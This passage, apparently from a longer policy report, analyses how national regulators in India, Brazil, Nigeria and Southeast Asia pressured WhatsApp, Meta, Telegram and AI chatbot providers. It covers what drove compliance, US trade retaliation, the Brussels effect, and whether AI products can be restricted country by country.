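| WhatsApp payments, Brazil, 2020 | Central bank order to Visa and Mastercard | Same day | Waited for authorisation | Transfers back after 315 days |
| WhatsApp privacy terms, India, 2021 | Competition order | 15 months until Meta promised to comply | Sued and appealed | Fine and opt-out upheld, advertising ban struck out, appeals pending |
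| AI permission advisory, India, 2024 | Ministry advisory | Never took effect | Industry objected | Permission clause dropped after two weeks |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil, 2024 | Data-protection interim order | About two weeks | Suspended its AI tools, then offered a plan | Order lifted after 59 days |
| WhatsApp privacy terms, Nigeria, 2024 | Consumer-law fine and order | No visible effect after 28 months | Appealed and threatened to leave | Settlement talks |
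| SIM rule, India, 2025 | Telecom cyber-security rules | Not in effect after a year | Lobbied | Deadline moved to 31 December 2026 |
| Grok, Southeast Asia, January 2026 | Blocking powers | Within a day | Gave commitments | Access back within about three weeks |
| AI chatbots on WhatsApp, Brazil, January 2026 | Competition interim order | Four days | Complied, sued, then charged a fee | Fee ruled a breach, inquiry open |
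| Telegram, India, June 2026 | Blocking power | Same day | Sued and lost | Week-long block upheld |
| WhatsApp usernames, India, July 2026 | Ministry notice citing safe harbour | Under a week | Waited | Apparently still off in December |

Eight of the twelve disputes involved only Meta, so any pattern may reflect one company's habits. All twelve became public, and outsiders would not know if a company had dropped a feature after a private call from a ministry. These cases are therefore more useful for ruling out a simple explanation than for confirming one.

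### Market size

Market size alone does not explain which companies complied. Meta held back usernames in India, one of its biggest markets, but it has also fought the country's competition authority since 2021. Telegram sued over the June block despite its large Indian audience. xAI satisfied Malaysia, a country of about 35 million people, in 12 days.

Meta has conceded almost nothing in Nigeria, which has more than six times Malaysia's population. If market size affects compliance, it must be size measured in revenue. Nigeria may fit that explanation, but Meta doesn't publish its revenue there.

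A large audience also restrains the government. In November 2025, 94% of WhatsApp's monthly users in India opened it every day, according to the TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana. Meta could hardly abandon those users, and no Indian government would want to be blamed if the app stopped working. The size of the audience helps explain why both sides keep talking, but it doesn't predict which will give in.

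### Payment systems and networks

Regulators got the fastest results when they controlled something the company needed. Brazil's central bank stopped WhatsApp payments in a day by writing to two card networks. In India, WhatsApp could not grow without the payment network's consent, so the network did not have to order anything. The blocks on Telegram and Grok also took effect almost at once, but blocks cut off lawful users and can miss the feature at issue.

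Control of a chokepoint doesn't explain every outcome. MeitY controlled no chokepoint when it wrote to WhatsApp about forwarding in 2018 and usernames in 2026, but WhatsApp gave way both times. In the Brazilian chatbot case, Meta held the chokepoint and CADE was trying to make the company open it. India's payment network has complete control over PhonePe and Google Pay but has never enforced its 30% limit on them. Control gets an order obeyed quickly only if the regulator is willing to accept disruption to the public.

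### Staff and legal exposure

The police and courts can act against WhatsApp's compliance officer in India, who received the username notice. This probably influenced the company's decision to wait, but companies don't discuss such fears in public.

In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil after a Supreme Court judge threatened its local representative with arrest. The court then blocked X, partly because the company no longer had a representative there. X appointed a new one and paid its fines before the service returned in October. Closing the office put X's staff out of the judge's reach but weakened its bargaining position.

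Exposure doesn't fully explain how companies responded. Meta has a Nigerian company, yet no Nigerian regulator is known to have collected a fine from it. Onmanorama's *SIM card verification mandatory for using WhatsApp in India* (2025) reported that India's telecom department had warned messaging apps of action under the Telecommunications Act and other laws if they ignored the SIM rule. The companies still lobbied for more time and got it. xAI, by contrast, made commitments to three Southeast Asian governments, though it is not known to have employed anyone in their countries.

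### Cost and legal strength

Companies tended to comply when a change cost them little and resist when it was expensive. This explanation fits more of the disputes than any other. WhatsApp lost little by delaying usernames in India or limiting forwards, and Meta lost little by sending Brazilians clearer notices about AI training. The more expensive demands, which the companies fought or lobbied against, concerned sharing data for advertising, carrying rival chatbots free of charge and checking continuously for a SIM card. WhatsApp did pay to move its payment data to India, but it could not have offered payments there otherwise.

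Two cases are hard to explain with the theory that companies comply when conceding costs less than refusing. WhatsApp challenged India's competition inquiry in court early on. In Nigeria, Meta could have offered users the consent settings it already ran for Europeans, at a cost that must have been small next to the fine. It may have feared that other countries would ask for the same. That is plausible, but if the cost of a concession includes whatever the next country might demand, the theory can explain almost any refusal.

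The theory is also partly circular, because outsiders often infer from a company's resistance that a change was expensive. The best independent evidence is the Indian competition authority's revenue figures, in which Meta's advertising revenue is far larger than WhatsApp's own income.

Legal strength is a poor predictor of compliance, and at first sight companies seem to comply less when the regulator's legal position is stronger. WhatsApp obeyed two sets of letters with a doubtful legal basis but fought the Indian and Nigerian authorities that had investigated for years and issued reasoned decisions. One reason is that regulators with weak powers tend to succeed only when they ask for little. Another is that companies can usually appeal a formal order instead of obeying it. India's 2024 AI advisory was the exception, a weak instrument that failed, probably because it threatened Indian start-ups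 as well as Google.

The legal strength of a regulator's order matters more later, when the order is challenged. CADE's order on chatbots survived Meta's lawsuit because the court accepted CADE's reasoning. India's appeal tribunal struck down the advertising ban partly because the competition authority had not explained the ban's length, and a Nigerian judge annulled the advertising regulator's penalty partly for lack of a fair hearing. WhatsApp's promise about usernames has no comparable legal basis.

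### Exit threats and the lawsuit over tracing

WhatsApp's most serious threat to leave a country concerns Rule 4(2) of India's 2021 IT Rules, which requires large messaging services to identify the first sender of a message when a court or an authorised official orders it. The rule limits these orders to serious matters such as public order, state security and sexual offences. An official may not issue one if a less intrusive method would work, and the service need not hand over the message's contents.

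WhatsApp sued in the Delhi High Court in May 2021, a day before the deadline to comply with the rules. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the sender and recipient can read them. WhatsApp argued that it could not know in advance which message the police would ask about, so it would have to keep a record linking every message to its first sender. It said this would violate the right to privacy, which India's Supreme Court recognised in 2017, and that the rule went beyond the Information Technology Act.

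The government replied that privacy is not absolute and that the company should find a technical solution. V. Kamakoti, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, had proposed one in 2019, which was to attach the first sender's phone number to each forwarded message. WhatsApp could do this without reading any messages, so the claim that tracing "breaks" encryption is too simple. But users would lose the assurance that nobody can later prove who wrote a private message. Tracing would also be easy to evade, because copying the text into a new message would start a new chain, which the police would trace to the person who copied it.

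In April 2024 WhatsApp's lawyer, Tejas Karia, told the court that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes". (Karia later became a judge of the same court and upheld the Telegram block.) The bench replied that privacy had to be balanced against other interests. Three months later Ashwini Vaishnaw said in Parliament that neither WhatsApp nor Meta had told the government about any plan to shut down in India.

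The case was still undecided in August 2026, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (2026), and no ruling has been reported since. Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, a 2024 judgment about Telegram in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia could not require a service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, because doing so would weaken protection for every user. India is not a party to the European convention, so the judgment could persuade an Indian court but not bind it. The Russian demand was also broader than India's, since it concerned the contents of messages.

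The delay suits both sides because the government keeps its rule and WhatsApp keeps its encryption. WhatsApp's threat to leave India is fairly believable because encryption is central to what it sells, and changing it for Indians would also affect people abroad who write to them. The threat is less believable because the company would lose about a sixth of its users by leaving. Nobody can know whether WhatsApp would leave until a court upholds the rule and an official insists on using it.

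No company carried out a threat to leave in any of the twelve disputes. Meta suspended its AI tools in Brazil in 2024 but kept Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp running. After Meta warned that it might leave Nigeria, the data-protection commission backed down, but the consumer commission kept its fine in place. A threat may therefore help a company against a regulator that already doubts its own case.

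### US trade pressure

American technology companies can also ask their own government for help. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. In July 2025, USTR announced a Section 301 investigation into what Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called "Brazil’s attacks on American social media companies" and other trade complaints.

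USTR (2026) issued its findings on 1 June. It objected to secret court orders requiring platforms to remove political content and suspend the profiles of US residents, sometimes worldwide. It also objected to fines, restrictions on companies' assets and the shutdown of a site, presumably X. It said Brazil had disadvantaged American payment companies by favouring its "national champion", meaning Pix.

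The summary of the findings mentions neither ANPD's order on AI training nor CADE's order on chatbots, though both directly restrained Meta. Washington may have cared more about political speech, or the chatbot order may have been hard to attack because it helped OpenAI.

On 15 July the United States announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. Greer said Brazil had punished American technology companies "for refusing to censor political speech" (USTR, 2026). By late October, duties of 25% and 37.5% covered $10.8 billion of Brazilian exports (Silva, *Brazil Awaits US Tariff Offer After Lula Win*, 2026). On 25 November the United States proposed a further 10% tariff on finished aircraft and an extra tariff on sugar to "help bring Brazil to the table", Greer said (Xinhua, *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports*, 2026).

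Brazil has not given way on the digital rules so far. It treated Pix as non-negotiable in the July talks, according to InfoMoney's *Tarifaço* (2026). After the November proposal, the government complained that Washington was trying to change Brazil's rules on Pix and digital trade, and said it "will not give in to this kind of threat". *Trump Weaponizes Tariffs Against PIX, Brazil’s Instant Payment System* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026), a partisan account that carries the full statement, reports that comments are due by 30 December and the hearing is on 14 January 2027.

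CADE does not seem to have been intimidated either. It announced its ruling against Meta's chatbot fee on 23 April, a week after American and Brazilian officials held formal consultations. Brazil's lower house has since passed a digital competition bill that Washington opposes. Pressure could still have had effects that left no record, such as an official deciding not to increase a fine.

The three Asian countries made promises about digital trade, but most of these are not in force.

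| Country | Digital commitment | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | To address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and negotiate rules later | No digital rules agreed, as far as is known |
| Indonesia | To accept US data protection as adequate for transfers of personal data | Government preparing to implement the agreement |
| Malaysia | Not to make US platforms pay part of their revenue into a domestic fund | Never ratified; minister calls the agreement void |

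India made its promise in the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), issued in February. A senior Indian official soon said that digital trade was not part of the interim deal and would wait for the full agreement (Surabhi, 2026, *India-US trade deal*). The two governments had hoped to sign the interim deal by the end of March (Outlook Business, 2026, *India–US Interim Deal Gives New Delhi Six Months to Decide*). The promise did not deter MeitY from sending its username notice five months after the joint statement. The United States also proposed new tariffs in November for 14 Asian economies, including India (Ariesta, 2026, *Trump Usulkan Tarif Baru, Sejumlah Negara Asia Mengaku Kecewa*).

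Indonesia made its data promise in a joint statement in July 2025. On 1 December 2026, its trade ministry was still preparing to carry out the wider agreement (Indonesia Tribune, *Trade Minister Budi Santoso Meets with US Government Delegation for Trade Discussions*, 2026). Indonesia had less reason to hurry by then, because Washington had just proposed an 18% tariff on its goods (Antara News, *Indonesia to pursue dialogue with US over proposed 18 percent tariff*, 2026).

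Malaysia signed its trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. The US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs behind the deal on 20 February 2026, and the Malaysian trade minister declared the deal "null and void" the next month, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) pointed out that the deal's legal status was unclear because neither government had sent a formal notice ending it.

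Malaysia blocked Grok, an American product, less than three months after signing its agreement and before the court ruling, and Indonesia blocked it while its own deal was unfinished. Neither country is known to have been punished for it. American pressure has had clearer results on taxes, since India abolished its 6% levy on foreign companies' online advertising in April 2025, during trade talks. Trade officials can measure what a tax costs a foreign company, whereas a block over sexual deepfakes is hard to attack in public.

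### Censorship and favouritism

Critics of these powers worry that a government can use a law against fraud to silence people or to help local companies. There is evidence for both fears. MeitY issued its 2024 AI advisory after a chatbot gave an unwelcome answer about the prime minister. Nigeria suspended Twitter in 2021 two days after the company deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. The Delhi High Court's Telegram judgment makes misuse easier by letting the government block whole platforms.

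Rules requiring local staff carry the same risk. Resident officers can take complaints from fraud victims, but the police can also question them. In May 2021 Delhi police went to Twitter's offices after the company had labelled a post by a spokesman for India's ruling party as "manipulated media".

The accusation that regulators favour domestic firms is somewhat plausible in payments, as Pix shows, but much less so in messaging, where the SIM rule and the username dispute also affected Indian apps.

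Defenders reply that without such powers foreign platforms would answer to nobody in the countries where they operate. WhatsApp's terms have long sent disputes with users in most of the world to courts in California, where a pensioner in Lucknow who has lost her savings is not going to sue. In Nigeria, it took a regulator to establish that WhatsApp gave Europeans more privacy rights than Nigerians. Malaysia had a similar problem with services run from abroad. In January 2025 it began requiring a licence for platforms with at least eight million local users, and its minister can now treat a company as registered even if it never applied, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MCMC’s announcement*. This settles which law applies but doesn't put anyone from the company within reach of a Malaysian court.

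Public Citizen, an American consumer group, made the same case to USTR in defence of Brazil. It argued that the US constitution's free-speech guarantee restrains only the American government, so it is not unreasonable for Brazil to apply its own speech law. It also argued that Brazil's rules serve legitimate public interests and treat domestic and foreign companies alike.

The argument is persuasive for social media but less so for payments. St Louis told the hearing, in *Written Testimony of Melinda St Louis*, that foreign payment companies merely had to satisfy Brazil's regulators before going to market. But WhatsApp's long wait to offer business payments suggests that a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still delay the regulator's competitors.

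The need for local accountability also doesn't settle who should hold companies accountable. Outsiders can hardly check an unpublished letter like MeitY's, whereas CADE published its reasons and had to defend them before a judge. India also has a more open route through its Supreme Court. *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures* (Anjum, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the court directed WhatsApp and similar services to tell it how they propose to prevent digital arrest scams. Unlike MeitY's letter, the court's orders are public, and the companies can contest them without defying the government.

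## When a national order changes the product elsewhere

Most of the orders from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Southeast Asia changed a product only in the issuing country, if at all. The European Union has a reputation for changing products beyond its borders, and the usual explanation for its success also shows what the other regulators lack.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and expanded the argument in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*. She noticed that companies often follow EU rules even in countries that don't require it, because selling one version of a product everywhere can be cheaper than making two. Bradford argued that this happens when five conditions are all met.

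- The market is too large and wealthy for companies to give up.
- The regulator has the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal nearly everywhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave for a country with looser rules.
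- The company can't cheaply make a separate version for that market.

India easily meets the fourth condition, since WhatsApp can't move its Indian users to another country. It meets the first only in part, because those users bring in little revenue. Regulatory capacity varies by authority. The order from Brazil's CADE survived in court, while India's MeitY relied on a letter with a doubtful legal basis and Nigeria's regulators are not known to have collected a fine.

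The third condition causes a less obvious problem. Bradford's argument works if rules run along one scale from lax to strict, so that a company can satisfy everyone by meeting the strictest. India's demand on usernames doesn't fit on that scale, because European privacy law encourages companies to reveal less about their users, while MeitY wanted WhatsApp to keep revealing phone numbers. No single design satisfies both. An opinion piece in Outlook Business that defends the ministry similarly observes that one feature was a privacy safeguard in one place and a public-safety concern in another. It concludes that companies can no longer design for California, Brussels or London and expect the result to suit Lucknow. That is a sensible conclusion, but it implies that India's rules will change products only in India.

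The fifth condition is not met in most of the disputes, because WhatsApp can sort its users by phone prefix. In 2012 Bradford cited privacy as a field where services such as Google's were technically hard to split by country, but companies have since become better at splitting them. Shortly before the EU's data-protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's.

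Scholars have mostly studied emerging markets as recipients of foreign rules. Brazil's data-protection law closely follows the European one, and the AI bill its Senate passed in December 2024 borrows the EU's approach of sorting systems by risk. Bradford calls such legal imitation a *de jure* effect, to distinguish it from companies changing products voluntarily. *The Beijing Effect* (2021), by Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, describes another route, in which China shapes data governance in emerging markets by supplying their digital infrastructure. Little of this work examines whether a rule made in Delhi or Brasília can have effects abroad.

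### Three kinds of spillover

A national order can affect users abroad if the company changes the product for everyone or other regulators copy the order. If the company instead learns to switch the feature off country by country, the order has no effect on users elsewhere.

| Dispute | Effect abroad | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp forwarding, India, 2018 | Product changed everywhere | WhatsApp might have set some limit anyway |
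| WhatsApp's threat to cut off users who refused its terms, India, 2021 | Threat dropped everywhere | Users outside India were angry too |
| Grok's edits of real people's photographs, January 2026 | Product changed everywhere | X credited no government |
| Meta's AI tools, Brazil, 2024 | None, tools switched off in Brazil only | Meta AI reached Bolivia and Paraguay late too, for unknown reasons |
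| AI chatbots on WhatsApp, Italy, Brazil and the EU, 2025–26 | Regulators made similar orders, and Meta made exceptions by territory | The EU might have acted without the other two |
| WhatsApp usernames, India, 2026 | Somalia copied the objection, and Meta kept launching elsewhere | Meta does not announce its list of countries in advance |

The payment disputes also belong to the third kind, since WhatsApp ran separate services in India and Brazil from the start. X's decision to limit some of Grok's images only where the law forbids them belongs there too.

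The European Commission's order in the chatbot dispute had no Brussels effect. It covers a rich market and threatens enormous penalties, but Meta does not seem to have opened WhatsApp to rival assistants in the rest of the world. Adding another phone prefix to its list of exemptions took Meta little effort.

It is harder to prove that one regulator copied another than that an order changed the product. India and Nigeria penalised the same WhatsApp terms within four months of each other, but both had opened their inquiries in the spring of 2021, soon after WhatsApp announced the terms. Malaysia blocked Grok a day after Indonesia did, but it had already sent two notices of its own. A worldwide launch gives many regulators the same complaint at the same time, so similar orders may have a common cause. There is stronger evidence of copying in the chatbot case, because CADE's investigators pointed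 to the Italian order when they answered Meta.

### Copycat demands over usernames

Somalia is the clearest case of a government copying India. Bhattacharya reported that experts had warned that giving in to India might encourage other governments to make the same demand. On 6 July, five days after MeitY's notice, Mustafa Yasin Sheikh, the head of Somalia's National Communications Authority, told Bloomberg that "Somalia is following India's example". Garowe Online quoted him in *After India, Somalia raises concerns over WhatsApp username feature* (2026), and the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle ran the same story under the title *India Objection to Whatsapp Username Switch Gets Somalia Backing* (2026).

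Like MeitY, Sheikh began his list of dangers with impersonation of officials and financial fraud (in Somalia's case, fraud against the mobile-money system). He added the armed group al-Shabaab, which the government has been fighting since 2006.

The Somali authority asked Meta to postpone the feature worldwide, according to Telecompaper's *Somalia urges Meta to delay WhatsApp usernames launch*. India had sought a delay only on its own territory. Meta did not postpone the feature, and began launching it in a first wave of countries the day after Sheikh spoke. It is unclear whether Somalia was ever on the list.

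The experts feared the effect of Meta yielding, but Somalia had probably objected before IANS reported Meta's promise to India on the evening of 6 July. The Somali authority seems to have copied India's request without waiting to learn whether it had worked. If so, a refusal by Meta would not have prevented Somalia's demand, although it might discourage later ones.

Somalia also had its own reasons. In August 2023 its government ordered internet providers to block TikTok and Telegram, partly because militants used them. In late July 2026 the communications minister, Ahmed Osman Dirie, said investigators depend on verified phone numbers and that al-Shabaab had used WhatsApp for extortion and propaganda, according to Africa.com's *Somalia Fears New WhatsApp Feature Could Aid Militants* (2026), a summary of a BBC report. Meta replied that users would still have to register a phone number and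 that the feature had safeguards against scams.

That answer is weaker in Somalia than in India. Police who see only a username have to ask Meta for the phone number, and WhatsApp is not known to have a compliance officer in Somalia they could press for it.

As of early December, no other government seems to have publicly asked Meta to hold back usernames. This is weak evidence against the fear that others will copy the request, because governments can write to Meta privately, and many countries may not have had the feature long enough for officials to notice it.

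In October WhatsApp introduced guest calling, which lets people join a call without an account, MacRumors reported. Guests might be harder to trace than users with usernames, though someone with an account has to invite them. No regulator seems to have objected publicly.

A country can copy the demand without having the same leverage. In July, Meta risked losing the goodwill of the government of its largest market, and Somalia could not make a comparable threat. But Meta loses little by leaving one small country off a list, so it might accept many such requests. Users there who wanted to hide their phone numbers would lose out, and if enough countries were missing, usernames would become less useful for everyone who messages people across borders.

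Meta has also built part of the username system for all countries at once. Since the spring, according to 360dialog, it has sent businesses worldwide a new identifier for each customer that can replace the phone number. The Indian notice did not undo that work, so Meta can quickly turn usernames on in India if the ministry relents, and off again if the ministry changes its mind.

### How far an AI product can be divided

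In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the EU's AI rules. They expected some of the rules to change products elsewhere, especially high-risk systems from large American companies. Part of their reasoning was that making separate versions of a product costs more when the versions diverge early in development. A company that has to collect different data for one version must repeat most of the later work, while changing a menu requires repeating almost none of it.

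By this reasoning, the reach of a national order depends on which part of an AI product it touches.

#### Features on company servers

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can easily withhold it from one country. In March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for training on personal data and no check on users' ages. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later with an age check and clearer privacy information. Users in other countries kept their access. Meta responded similarly to Brazil's order on AI training the next year.

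Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training. Italy had demanded a way for people to object to the use of their data, and OpenAI had said it was working on privacy controls, so the order probably hastened the setting without being its only cause. Offering a privacy control worldwide costs little when most people never open it, while switching off the whole service worldwide would be expensive.

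#### Changes made in training

A national rule that changes how a model is trained can affect everyone who uses that model. The best example from an emerging market is China, whose rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download. WIRED found that some of the model's refusals came from a filter in DeepSeek's own app and disappeared when people ran the model elsewhere. Others remained because the model had learned them in training. A Chinese rule could therefore affect the answers a user in São Paulo gets, even on a computer with no connection to China.

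Not every rule on training will be noticeable abroad. If Meta kept its promise to Brazil's ANPD not to train on posts from minors' accounts, its later models lack those posts in every country, but the posts are such a small share of the training data that nobody is likely to notice a difference.

Developers can also avoid the cost of retraining by adding a filter to the finished model in one country. A filter is usually less thorough than retraining because users may get past it by rephrasing their requests. xAI promised to adapt Grok for the Philippines and could attempt this without retraining the model.

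#### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Once a developer publishes them, neither the developer nor a regulator can get all the copies back.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator released in 2022, remained available after its publisher withdrew it. Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that its training dataset included images of child sexual abuse, and recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 where feasible. Runway, which had published the weights, removed its copy from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2024. Other users had already made copies, and one of them uploaded a replacement to the same site. No government had ordered the removal, but an order to Runway would not have removed those copies either.

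A licence can exclude a country without keeping the model out of it. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. Large companies probably obey such a term because they have lawyers and want to protect their reputations, but someone at home can still download the model from a mirror site.

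Once a model's weights are public, regulators can still act against a business that offers an app built on them, and they can ask a website to take down a copy. But an order meant to change the model itself has to come before the weights are released, and few of the authorities in these disputes have the power to issue one.

#### Late launches and missing launches

Google opened its chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, to more than 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out Brazil and the European Union until 13 July. Ireland's data regulator had said publicly that Google had not given it enough information before a planned EU launch. Google gave no such explanation for Brazil, and no Brazilian order seems to have caused the delay.

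OpenAI has not officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, where a foreign chatbot would need a registration it has little chance of getting. OpenAI itself also restricts use from China. Apple spent more than a year waiting to bring its AI features there. Both companies released their products elsewhere without changing them for the Chinese regulator.
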